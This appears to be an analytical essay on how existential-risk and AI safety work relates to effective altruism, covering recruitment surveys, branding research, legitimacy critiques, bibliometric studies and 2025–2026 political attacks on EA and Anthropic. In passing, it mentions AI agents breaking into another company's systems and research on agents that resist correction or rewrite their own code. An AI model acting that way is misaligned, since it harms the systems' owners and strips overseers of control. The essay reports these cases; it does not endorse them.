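Nick Laing thought many people would agree that extinction is bad but few would devote their lives to preventing it without a richer philosophy behind them. But a commenter called Vanessa had made reducing AI risk her life's mission, though she isn't a longtermist and doubts that she is an effective altruist. She was also willing to hire talented people who just found the mathematics interesting. Laing said he would love to see someone try the idea and prove him wrong.

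David Nash wanted to go further than Zabel, because senior professionals tend to care more about AI or biosecurity specifically than about existential risk in general. Two other readers applied her worry about honesty to her own proposal. One disliked persuading people with reasons that the recruiters themselves didn't find the most compelling. The other noted that a campaign promising to stop people dying would be misleading if it ignored nuclear war and any other disaster that killed "only" 90% of humanity.

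### How people entered the field

Zabel's concession rested on her own experience, but her team also surveyed 217 people in late 2020, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. According to Open Philanthropy, they first encountered EA or related ideas at a median age of 20, and for 36% of them this involved a friend or other personal contact. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reports that respondents gave about 40% of the credit for the largest influences on them to organisations, 30% to particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion sites. The EA groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of the credit given to groups.

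*EA Survey 2022* found that 58.0% of effective altruists overall named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved. Personal contact with members came next at 44.0%, followed by groups at 36.8%.

Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023, most of them working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. It asked each person to list the four biggest influences on their career, without suggesting any answers. These were some of the most common:

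| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |

Overall, 60% of respondents named a programme the funder was supporting. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses this survey to argue that AI safety would have grown much less without active recruitment. That may be true, but 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer and has an interest in the conclusion.

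The 60% can include people who did not come through EA, because the funder also supports programmes that teach only AI safety, and not all university groups are EA groups. Adam Kaufman of Redwood joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club, met Shlegeris at one of its retreats and then went through MATS. Only 2% of respondents named MATS, but the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the programme was much smaller than it is now.

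None of these surveys shows what share of the field came through EA, because of how they chose respondents. Rose says the 2020 survey was designed to study promising people influenced by EA or related ideas. The EA Survey's respondents are effective altruists. Coefficient found some of its 2023 respondents through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, and Asya warns that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because they knew who was asking. All three surveys could easily have missed a scientist who joined a government institute after reading about AI in a newspaper.

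Even a perfect count of the people who entered a field through EA would not show how many would have entered it anyway, or how many good candidates EA drove away. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in a field came through EA, and 35 of those would have found the work anyway, so EA added 25. If its name also drove away 30 good candidates, the field has five fewer people than it would have had without EA. If it drove away only five, the field has 20 more. A survey of the 100 would produce the same results in both cases. Rose acknowledges this problem, describing the 2020 survey as mainly data about success stories, since people whom EA repelled completely would never have been in it. Open Philanthropy also expected to have missed many people who were doing valuable work.

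Personal accounts give some idea of who would have come anyway. Neel Nanda, who now researches AI safety at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. At Cambridge he joined the EA group, and a call with 80,000 Hours made an AI safety career seem more practical. But he had found both EA and the rationalists at 14, through Harry Potter fan fiction, so the rationalists might have recruited him without EA. The founder of Apollo Research says that his organisation would not exist without MATS, but MATS is a training programme for only one field. Asya picked these accounts as illustrations, and people are often wrong about what they would otherwise have done.

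A trial would be more convincing. A funder could pay for EA groups at some universities and AI safety groups at similar ones, then compare what the students were doing several years later. The nearest thing to a trial so far is the change since 2023. Asya believes people now more often come across AI safety without going through EA. If so, the field can recruit without teaching EA first, even though EA's largest funder still pays for much of the recruiting.

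### What the public thinks of the names

Experiments with the general public can reach some of the people these surveys miss. Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies and weighted the answers to match the national population.

| People | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 American adults | Eight causes, each in a milder or a more controversial wording | The milder wording usually did better |
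| About 2,100 American adults | Nine names, shown as the name alone, a description alone, or both | Longtermism did poorly every way |
| About 1,200 British adults | Broad movements and particular causes, with names and descriptions | AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction did best |

In the second study, "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, a field that tries to reduce threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. People liked the name "existential risk reduction" more than "longtermism", and they liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" nearly as much as the names about effective giving. MacAskill had reported a similar result in the comments on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, where he said that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential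 risk" in earlier Rethink tests.

Effective altruism came only slightly behind the leaders in Britain, level with effective giving and action on climate change. Longtermism was far behind, and Rethink estimated that about 70% of people would choose effective giving over it. People also most wanted to learn about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety. Bettors on the prediction site Manifold got four of six questions about the outcomes wrong, and they had expected effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction.

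These results support Zabel's view that recruiters should drop "longtermism" from their opening pitch. They provide less evidence about her plan to tell people that they might die. More controversial wordings generally did worse, but a description of pandemic work that mentioned the destruction of humanity was as popular as one about stronger health systems. Differences between the descriptions may also have hurt longtermism, since its description referred to a future "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the one for catastrophic risk listed familiar dangers. And the studies measured whether people liked an idea, not whether they would change careers to work on it. A name that doesn't appeal to most of the public could still attract a few hundred excellent researchers.

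Funders took the question seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* describes a grant of $88,240 for experiments on branding. *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* notes that the team Zabel had led dropped both "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from its name. The larger Longtermism team became the Global Catastrophic Risks team. In a reply to *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, an organisation that recommends charities said it had changed its label to include people with different motives, partly because it found Zabel's memo convincing.

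### Whether the field still needs effective altruists

By 2025 some of EA's leaders thought the change had gone too far. MacAskill noted that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses, and that people deeply involved in AI safety had started to treat EA as a "legacy movement". He wrote that Zabel's advice may have been right when she gave it, but that the collapse of FTX and the sudden interest in AI had since pushed people much further in that direction.

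Other members complain about colleagues who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They fear that these colleagues will forget why they chose the work. An organisation might moderate its message to gain influence, then hire staff who never shared its original aim, and end up working on small problems because doing so gains it allies in government. This could happen, but keeping the EA label wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

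Koehler (2025), the web director of 80,000 Hours, which had by then made AI its main focus, gave the fullest defence of the link in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. She argued that nobody yet knows which projects will help, so the field needs people who can think for themselves and change course. Worries about people using AI to seize power, for example, had only recently become prominent. She compared the field to a start-up still testing its products, not yet a factory that could simply hire more workers.

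Koehler also wanted a movement that talks openly about right and wrong. AI will raise moral questions that common sense can't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights. People will also be able to gain money and status from AI by doing the wrong thing, and a moral community can reward them for refusing. She found the rationalists flexible but less focused on doing good. The professional AI safety community seemed to her more interested in practical action than in moral questions, and more concerned with human interests alone. She would have liked a new movement built for the purpose, but thought it would be hard to create and would probably fail.

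One colleague who commented on Koehler's memo doubted that EA teaches people much, and thought its ideas mostly attract people who already think that way and put them in touch with each other. If that's right, the field mainly needs a way to find such people, and EA is only one possible way. EA would be harder to replace if it changes how people think, as Koehler believes it often does.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, disputed that EA makes people flexible. "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic", she wrote, and she saw no sign that members were willing to reconsider their support for the company. In reply, Ben West estimated from his own experience that effective altruists usually made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Elmore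 responded that she was concerned about where the training leads, because jobs at the companies attract so many of the best people.

Caleb Parikh listed respected AI safety figures and said that nearly all the best contributors hold values typical of EA, whether or not they use the name. A commenter, David T, pointed out that this could be circular. If EA tells its members that certain small institutes matter most, and those institutes then fill with its members, one would expect the "top" people to share its values. MacAskill repeated Parikh's list because much of his own evidence was confidential, so the two defences partly rely on the same names.

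The best independent check is a small survey by Justen, Base and Li, who wrote to 54 AI safety experts in 2023 and heard back from 19. Most thought that engaging with EA tends to improve people's work on AI safety, because it teaches them to reason well and set sensible priorities. A few said it could lead promising researchers into abstract or useless projects. Most also agreed that EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism ran the survey, and they admit that they are less likely to know experts with a low opinion of EA. The respondents were therefore probably more favourable to EA than other experts, which makes their support for dropping the brand more striking.

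MacAskill's own argument depends less on conventional AI safety. He wanted EA to take up neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups and how space should be governed. Some employers pay new safety researchers around $1 million a year, so AI safety can attract people without EA's help. Hardly anyone has a career path into the neglected areas, and he thought this work especially suited people who take strange ideas seriously and change their minds quickly.

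MacAskill described the movement with an equation from economics, V = A × K<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1−α</sup>. V is the good the movement does, K is its money, L is its labour, A stands for its culture, institutions and knowledge, and α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much money matters compared with labour. A 10% improvement in A raises V by 10%, which is a bigger gain when the movement has more money and people. MacAskill expected billions of dollars in new donations, so he wanted to put more effort into improving the culture, even ahead of recruiting members. The equation shows why a good culture could be valuable, but the field would benefit just as much if that culture came from somewhere else.

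MacAskill also doubted that universities should replace their EA groups with AI safety groups. A typical member is about 20 and needs roughly three years to become useful, so a student who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028. That student would be too late to help if dangerous AI arrived before then, and MacAskill thought the neglected questions would matter more if it arrived much later. He accepted that AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom that EA groups might miss, and suggested having both, with some shared events.

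### The cost to work on poverty and animals

Some of the harm from linking existential risk prevention to EA falls on EA's other causes. Zabel reported that some members who work on global health or animal welfare feel that colleagues focused on existential risk damage their reputation and take over things they value, such as the main EA conferences. A malaria specialist with time for two conferences a year has less reason to choose one where most people want to talk about AI.

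These causes can also lose people. In a comment on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, one reader complained that 80,000 Hours commonly steers people away from careers that would do a great deal of good in other fields. The reader said friends had left very promising paths because someone told them they would do more good in AI safety. People who agree with 80,000 Hours about AI would see this as the shared movement working as intended, while those who disagree would see it as taking talented people away from better work. This is a serious matter because more than half of the members in the 2022 survey said 80,000 Hours had helped to bring them into the movement.

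Existential risk work gained credibility from the movement's other causes. Zabel thought EA's success in helping the global poor had made this work seem less strange, though by 2023 she believed the advantage had mostly or entirely gone. GiveWell's rapid growth suggests that global health hasn't lost donors overall. It is more likely to have lost members' time and careers, but nobody has measured this.

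Separation could hurt these causes too, depending on how it happens. If the only EA group at a university turns into an AI safety group, a student who might have spent a career on malaria or farm animals may never hear the case for doing so. Keeping the EA group and starting a separate AI safety group avoids this. Most of the experts who answered Justen and colleagues wanted separate EA and AI safety groups at the top 20 universities, but they were unsure about doing the same across the top 100.

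## Whose judgement decides which risks matter

A field that recruits through friends, forums and a handful of universities tends to end up with people who think alike, and they then decide which dangers deserve attention. This matters more when their decisions impose a great deal on people who never had a say, as when a researcher persuades governments to watch every citizen for signs of bomb-making. It hardly matters for many other decisions, such as a donor's choice to pay for a study of asteroids, which imposes nothing on anyone.

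A group has representative legitimacy if the people affected by its decisions have a fair say in them. A group can lack it and still be right about the facts, just as a surgeon who operates without consent may have made the correct diagnosis. A group can also be popular without it, as when the public trusts a committee that never consults anybody.

### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the existential risk field lacks the legitimacy to decide which risks matter. According to the paper, these choices affect everyone, but the people who make them are few and unrepresentative, and the field relies on contested moral and technical assumptions. It concludes that more people should have a say and that researchers should use a wider range of methods. Both researchers worked in the field at the time, Carla Zoe Cremer at Bostrom's Future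 of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Extinction would affect everyone, and Cremer and Kemp argue that attempts to prevent it could too. Their main example is a safeguard that Bostrom discussed against technologies that could devastate civilisation. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send drones or police to stop anyone who looked dangerous. Some people would find this reassuring, while others would consider it a catastrophe in itself. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that drastic powers save lives.

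In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to a set of moral assumptions they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human), total utilitarianism (which counts creating more happy people as a good) and a strong form of longtermism. Under this approach, failing to reach the highest feasible level of technology is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress would therefore be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

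The numbers can also crowd out everything else. Bostrom considered a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people could live in the future. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth this many lives in expectation:

0.01 × 10<sup>54</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>32</sup>

No benefit to the eight billion people alive today could compete with that. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold the views behind such calculations. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be even fewer. Cremer and Kemp have no survey of how many members of the public accept all of these views, but they are probably right that few do.

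This objection weakens the case for preventing extinction less than it weakens the case for the field's other work. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that many moral theories condemn extinction, and ordinary concern for living people justifies a good deal of spending to prevent it. People disagree more about outcomes that humanity would survive.

Cremer and Kemp complained that the field tends to treat new technology as unstoppable. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* called AI the biggest risk of the century, yet recommended research on making it safe instead of stopping or delaying it. Cremer and Kemp noticed that the same researchers were more willing to ban dangerous biology, and suspected that they wanted AI more. They offered weather warfare as a counterexample: the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research.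 Their criticism fits the field less well now that campaigners such as Holly Elmore want a pause and the head of Anthropic wants slower development.

They also think the field focuses too much on hazards and too little on what makes societies fragile. Climate scientists treat risk as a product of the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and the response. A researcher who looks only for supervolcanoes would miss a medium-sized eruption near critical infrastructure, which could do enormous harm through its knock-on effects.

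### How narrow the field is

Cremer and Kemp say the field of existential risk studies is an elite as the political theorist Hélène Landemore defines it, a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate its upper levels. It depends heavily on very rich donors. Its members also influence governments. A vision-setting report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risk, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, cited Ord.

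The demographic evidence in their paper is thin. They say the field is unrepresentative in income, class, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality and religion, but their only figures come from a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association. About 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey is nearly two decades old and covers an association that overlaps only partly with risk research. A better clue is the prominence of four famous universities in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey.

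Cremer and Kemp's claim that one approach dominates is also open to dispute. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres agree that a techno-utopian outlook helped to unify it in the 2000s. But they describe several successive "waves" of research, which differ in their definitions, values and methods. Bostrom's early papers are a poor guide to what everyone in the field now believes.

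### What giving more people a say would achieve

Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers separate the study of what could cause a catastrophe from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. They want the field to recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and they want citizens' assemblies to discuss its policy proposals before governments adopt them.

They argue that this would produce better decisions as well as fairer ones. They cite Hong and Page, who found, in theory and in computer models, that a diverse group can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are each more accurate individually. This finding is encouraging for problems where people can recognise a better answer when someone finds it, but less helpful for extinction, because the group may never learn who was right.

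Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to help guard against catastrophe, because people are unlikely to tolerate disasters that could kill them. Climate assemblies have recommended strong action, and surveys show little support for using nuclear weapons. But voters have tolerated neglect, such as American underspending on biosecurity. An assembly might still do better than an election, since its members have time to study the subject and hear from experts.

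### Money and criticism

After FTX collapsed, Cremer described the paper's background in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). She wrote that disagreeing with some of EA's core assumptions had become exhausting. By 2021, she and Kemp thought much of the methodology in "a field funded, populated, and driven by EAs" made no sense, and they hoped criticism would make room for other approaches.

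Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes with ties to the donors they were writing about. They disclosed in their funding note that the Future of Humanity Institute had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre. They therefore had something to lose by criticising the field. But the institutes employed them while they criticised it, almost two dozen people reviewed the draft, and Cremer and Kemp republished their argument in an academic anthology in 2024.

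Other critics stayed anonymous. In January 2023 a group who called themselves committed effective altruists published *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?* on EA's forum. They thought that many members agreed with much of their criticism but kept quiet because speaking up could end their careers, shut them out of EA spaces and rule out future funding. One reader replied that EA seemed unusually open to criticism, and asked which critics had suffered apart from Cremer and Kemp. The group answered that frightened people don't publish, so examples would be scarce. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. A funder could help by publishing how often it rejects applicants who have criticised it, compared with similar applicants who haven't.

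Members were more receptive to Cremer's proposed reforms than this dispute suggests. When Griffes (2023) posted a link to her article on the forum, a reader called JWS found its concerns very legitimate, apart from a few "potshots". Another post, *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, recommended adopting many of her proposals but treated democratic control of funding as more complicated. The money belongs to the donors, who can stop giving. A vote among EA members would also move power only from a few rich people to a somewhat larger group with similar views, and not to people outside the movement, such as a fisherman in Indonesia who has never heard of it.

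### How a view of risk spreads

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to share a picture of the danger. They called this picture and the habits that support it an epistemic culture, meaning how a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept as knowledge. They traced three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) that brought several communities together. They also described four ways members develop these ideas and pass them on: online community-building through careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

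In one year, a student could easily read a recommendation from 80,000 Hours to work in AI safety, a forum post containing a forecast, a research paper that cites the forecast, and an announcement of a prize for extending the paper. The student would seem to have four reasons to worry about AI, but they could all come from the same small group of people.

Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP) summarised this research when it announced a talk by Ahmed. According to the announcement, the community's members are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which guarantees them a continuing voice in debates about AI. CITP added that outsiders need to understand how the community combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge before they can evaluate those claims.

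This is useful advice, but the origin of a belief doesn't tell us whether it is true. A forecast can spread through friends and prizes and still be accurate. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to study one community in depth rather than parallel ones, such as people who work on harms AI already causes. Their paper therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, which also have careers advice, favourite forecasts and prizes.

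The choice of questions can also introduce a community's assumptions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview project, first asked participants whether there would be a human-level AI and what it would probably look like. It defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than people. Someone who studies biased hiring software would probably have started with a different question and might have ended up with a different list of important problems.

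### What researchers publish, and with whom

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked for the people left out when AI safety is treated as the prevention of existential catastrophe. They worried that this view could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and make people who doubt the risk of catastrophe resist safety measures in general.

"AI Safety for Everyone" searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added another 117. After screening, the review kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its data contain errors. The smallest group, and the closest to the fears of the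 existential risk community, dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI agent that might resist correction or rewrite its own code.

Their method helped produce this result. A search for "robust" is bound to find papers about noisy data. They also left out the LessWrong and AI Alignment forums and included few papers that weren't peer reviewed, although people who worry about existential risk publish much of their work in these ways. Their search ended in November 2023. The review shows that many engineers work on safety without needing any view about extinction. It can't show who has the most influence, because one popular book may affect a government more than a hundred papers on noisy data.

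How important EA looks also depends on what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that this definition conflicts with the way researchers and organisations in the field talk. EA is a small part of a large field under this definition, but much more central under a narrower one that covers only catastrophic risks.

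In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which they take to cover fairness, accountability and present-day harm. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as mixed if it matched keywords from both fields, and an author as mixed if their papers together matched both.

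| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

They then studied co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Chance doesn't explain this divide, because only about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one field if the researchers in the two "only" columns had chosen partners at random.

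The headline figure may still exaggerate it. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation has only two groups:

(73.5 + 56.8) ÷ (73.5 + 56.8 + 26.5) = 83.1%

Here 73.5 stands for collaborations within safety, 56.8 for those within ethics and 26.5 for those between them. These figures cover only two groups, so mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, must be missing or assigned to one side. However, "mixed" is a loose label, since one stray keyword could put an author in that group. Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the fields were fragile, with 5% of papers providing more than 85% of them.

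They describe EA as a heavy influence on AI safety, but they didn't record which authors belonged to the movement. They also didn't compare the two fields with another pair of neighbouring specialities. Researchers usually write with people who share their methods, so some of this separation would probably exist without EA.

### The case for a small group with shared assumptions

Buck Shlegeris's point that safety researchers need common ground applies most strongly to a young, small field, which would make little progress on the details if its members debated at every meeting whether its subject was real. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who feared AI escaped some of academia's burdens, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building a separate intellectual world. Outside reviewers are slow and often conservative, but they catch mistakes.

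AI is the best example of what such a group can do. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the field often ranked AI above climate change, even though there was far more data on climate change. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's systems. This doesn't show that AI will cause extinction or settle how it compares with climate change. But if everyone had waited for comparable data before starting work, far fewer people would have been ready to study what the agents did.

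Voting can't establish how easily a virus spreads or whether a safety test works. Wider participation may also dilute attention to extreme outcomes. Rethink Priorities found that people usually preferred milder descriptions of a cause, so a panel that needed broad agreement might prepare for another Covid and ignore a much worse pandemic. Roytburg and Miller report a related complaint from engineers, who say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for them to know what to change in a system. Researchers in AI ethics complain that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming.

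These arguments support leaving factual questions to specialists, but they don't show that specialists should decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Suppose experts agree a new AI system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several cancers. A healthy 25-year-old and a dying 70-year-old could both accept the 2% estimate and still disagree about whether to switch the system on, and knowing more about computers wouldn't settle their disagreement.

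### Which problems come from effective altruism

Physicists faced this problem years before EA existed. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first circulated in 2000, examined how scientists had judged the danger that experiments might cause a global catastrophe. It objected that those in charge of the experiments chose which scientists to consult, and that these scientists then applied their own standards of acceptable risk, which might not match those of the public or even of experts in risk analysis. The problem arose without a shared movement or an unusual moral theory, because it was enough that a small group of specialists decided a technical question alone.

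EA didn't invent the techno-utopian approach, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk is older than the movement, but it did give the approach more money, recruits and access to officials. It can also make disagreement unusually risky, because one circle may provide a member's grants, friends, conferences and sense of being a good person. A physicist who annoys a funder may lose a grant, but will probably keep the other three.

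EA's donors don't control everything that researchers study. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares grants with publications and finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. AI companies also pay for a lot of interpretability research, which would help to explain the gap. The paper also reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Government institutes, unlike private donors, at least answer to elected politicians. But they can be secretive, and Cremer and Kemp give a warning from the nuclear age, when the American government used the danger of war to justify much greater secrecy and to let the president alone order a launch. If EA left the field and defence ministries took its place, ordinary people might have even less say.

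Asking more experts would reduce any one movement's influence over what is accepted as fact. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, drew on 272 international experts in a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. That group is much wider than the staff of a few institutes, but it still consists of experts. Citizens' assemblies would be needed to include everyone else. EA's donors could pay for them without cutting their ties to the field, provided that somebody else chose the members and the questions.

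## Public trust and political attack

One reason to separate existential risk work from EA is to protect the work's perceived legitimacy, so that the public and officials accept that the people doing it are entitled to be heard. Without perceived legitimacy, a citizens' assembly on AI could give people a fair say and still achieve little, because ministers who disliked its funder might ignore its report. EA's most famous donor went to prison for fraud, and some EA members care about things most people find odd, such as whether shrimp can suffer. Outsiders who connect EA with work on catastrophic risks may hold both against that work.

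The argument has three premises:

1. The people whose support matters connect risk work with EA.
2. The connection makes them less willing to support it.
3. Separating the two would break the connection.

One weak premise can make the whole benefit of separation small. Suppose that 20% of voters connect existential risk prevention with EA, that this lowers their support for a safety law by 10 percentage points, and that separation would make half of them forget the connection. Separation would then raise overall support by 0.20 × 10 × 0.5 = 1 percentage point. These numbers are invented, but they show how a movement could have a terrible reputation among people who know it and still lose a campaign very few votes. Officials are different because everyone in a small government office may have heard of EA, and their opinion of it may matter more than that of a million voters who haven't.

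### From Politico to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2023, Politico published an investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the year before. The three senators the Senate majority leader relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

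A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of fellows working in Congress, and other groups also do so. Supporters and critics agreed that the fellows were there largely because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. But Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that they would distract from the biased and intrusive systems already in use. She also thought that licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network favoured, would protect the biggest companies from competition. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

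Horizon's director said that the programme had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Bordelon found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. The director didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson wouldn't say how much the funder had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. Leaving those questions unanswered made a fairly ordinary fellowship look secretive. Four days after the investigation appeared, Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

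Bordelon also wrote about RAND, a large think tank whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In the spring of 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million to spend on AI and biosecurity at Matheny's discretion. That April a RAND researcher emailed a plan for licensing AI to several people at a network of policy groups and asked them to keep it, and his name, "off the public internet". RAND said he made the request because the plan wasn't final.

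Matheny himself became the target in 2025, when an anonymous former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who shared his fears about AI into government and its contractors. The main evidence was a 2017 talk to an EA audience, in which Matheny said that there was a lot of "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs and that even fairly junior posts could carry great influence.

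RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny believed in a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson said that RAND did not view AI mainly as an existential threat and that much of its current work supported President Trump's own AI plan. Matheny had played "no role" in writing Biden's 2023 order on AI, the spokesperson added, although RAND researchers had given technical advice when policymakers asked. None of the answers Fox News printed defended EA. Many churches, unions and universities encourage their members to work in government, but Matheny's talk was damaging because he had urged listeners to take these jobs "as effective altruists", which made it easy to describe ordinary careers as infiltration.

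That November, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the much broader charge that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used more than $1 billion from EA donors to manufacture Americans' distrust of AI. The Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reported his claim in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few people. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, he cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

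Weiss-Blatt's work is reasonable evidence that a few donors pay for many groups. The polls are poor evidence that those donors changed American opinion, because China and the United States also differ in their news media, governments and experience of economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. He cited no poll, but if he is right, the donors' $1 billion publicity campaign did not make most people worry about those dangers.

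### The attacks of 2026

Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration started over policy. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company was lobbying Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the government use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), labelled the company a "supply chain risk". He accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, in a statement copied into the EA Forum post *Department of War*. Officials were using EA against the company months before Amodei called for slower AI development.

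The attacks spread after he made that call in September. One of the department's accounts on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported both remarks and Trump's view that an AI takeover was a "hoax". Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

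The memo followed a week later. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it for Axios, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the writer was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House, though the memo was circulating there. AFP's article in the Khaleej Times is therefore slightly wrong to call it a White House memo. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, and named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement.

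The complaints about foreigners, shrimp, future people and machine minds have little to do with whether AI could kill Americans alive now. The adviser apparently found EA's other causes easier to attack than its warnings about AI. People who want separation can fairly cite this as evidence, because a campaign that talked only about protecting living people would have given the adviser much less to attack.

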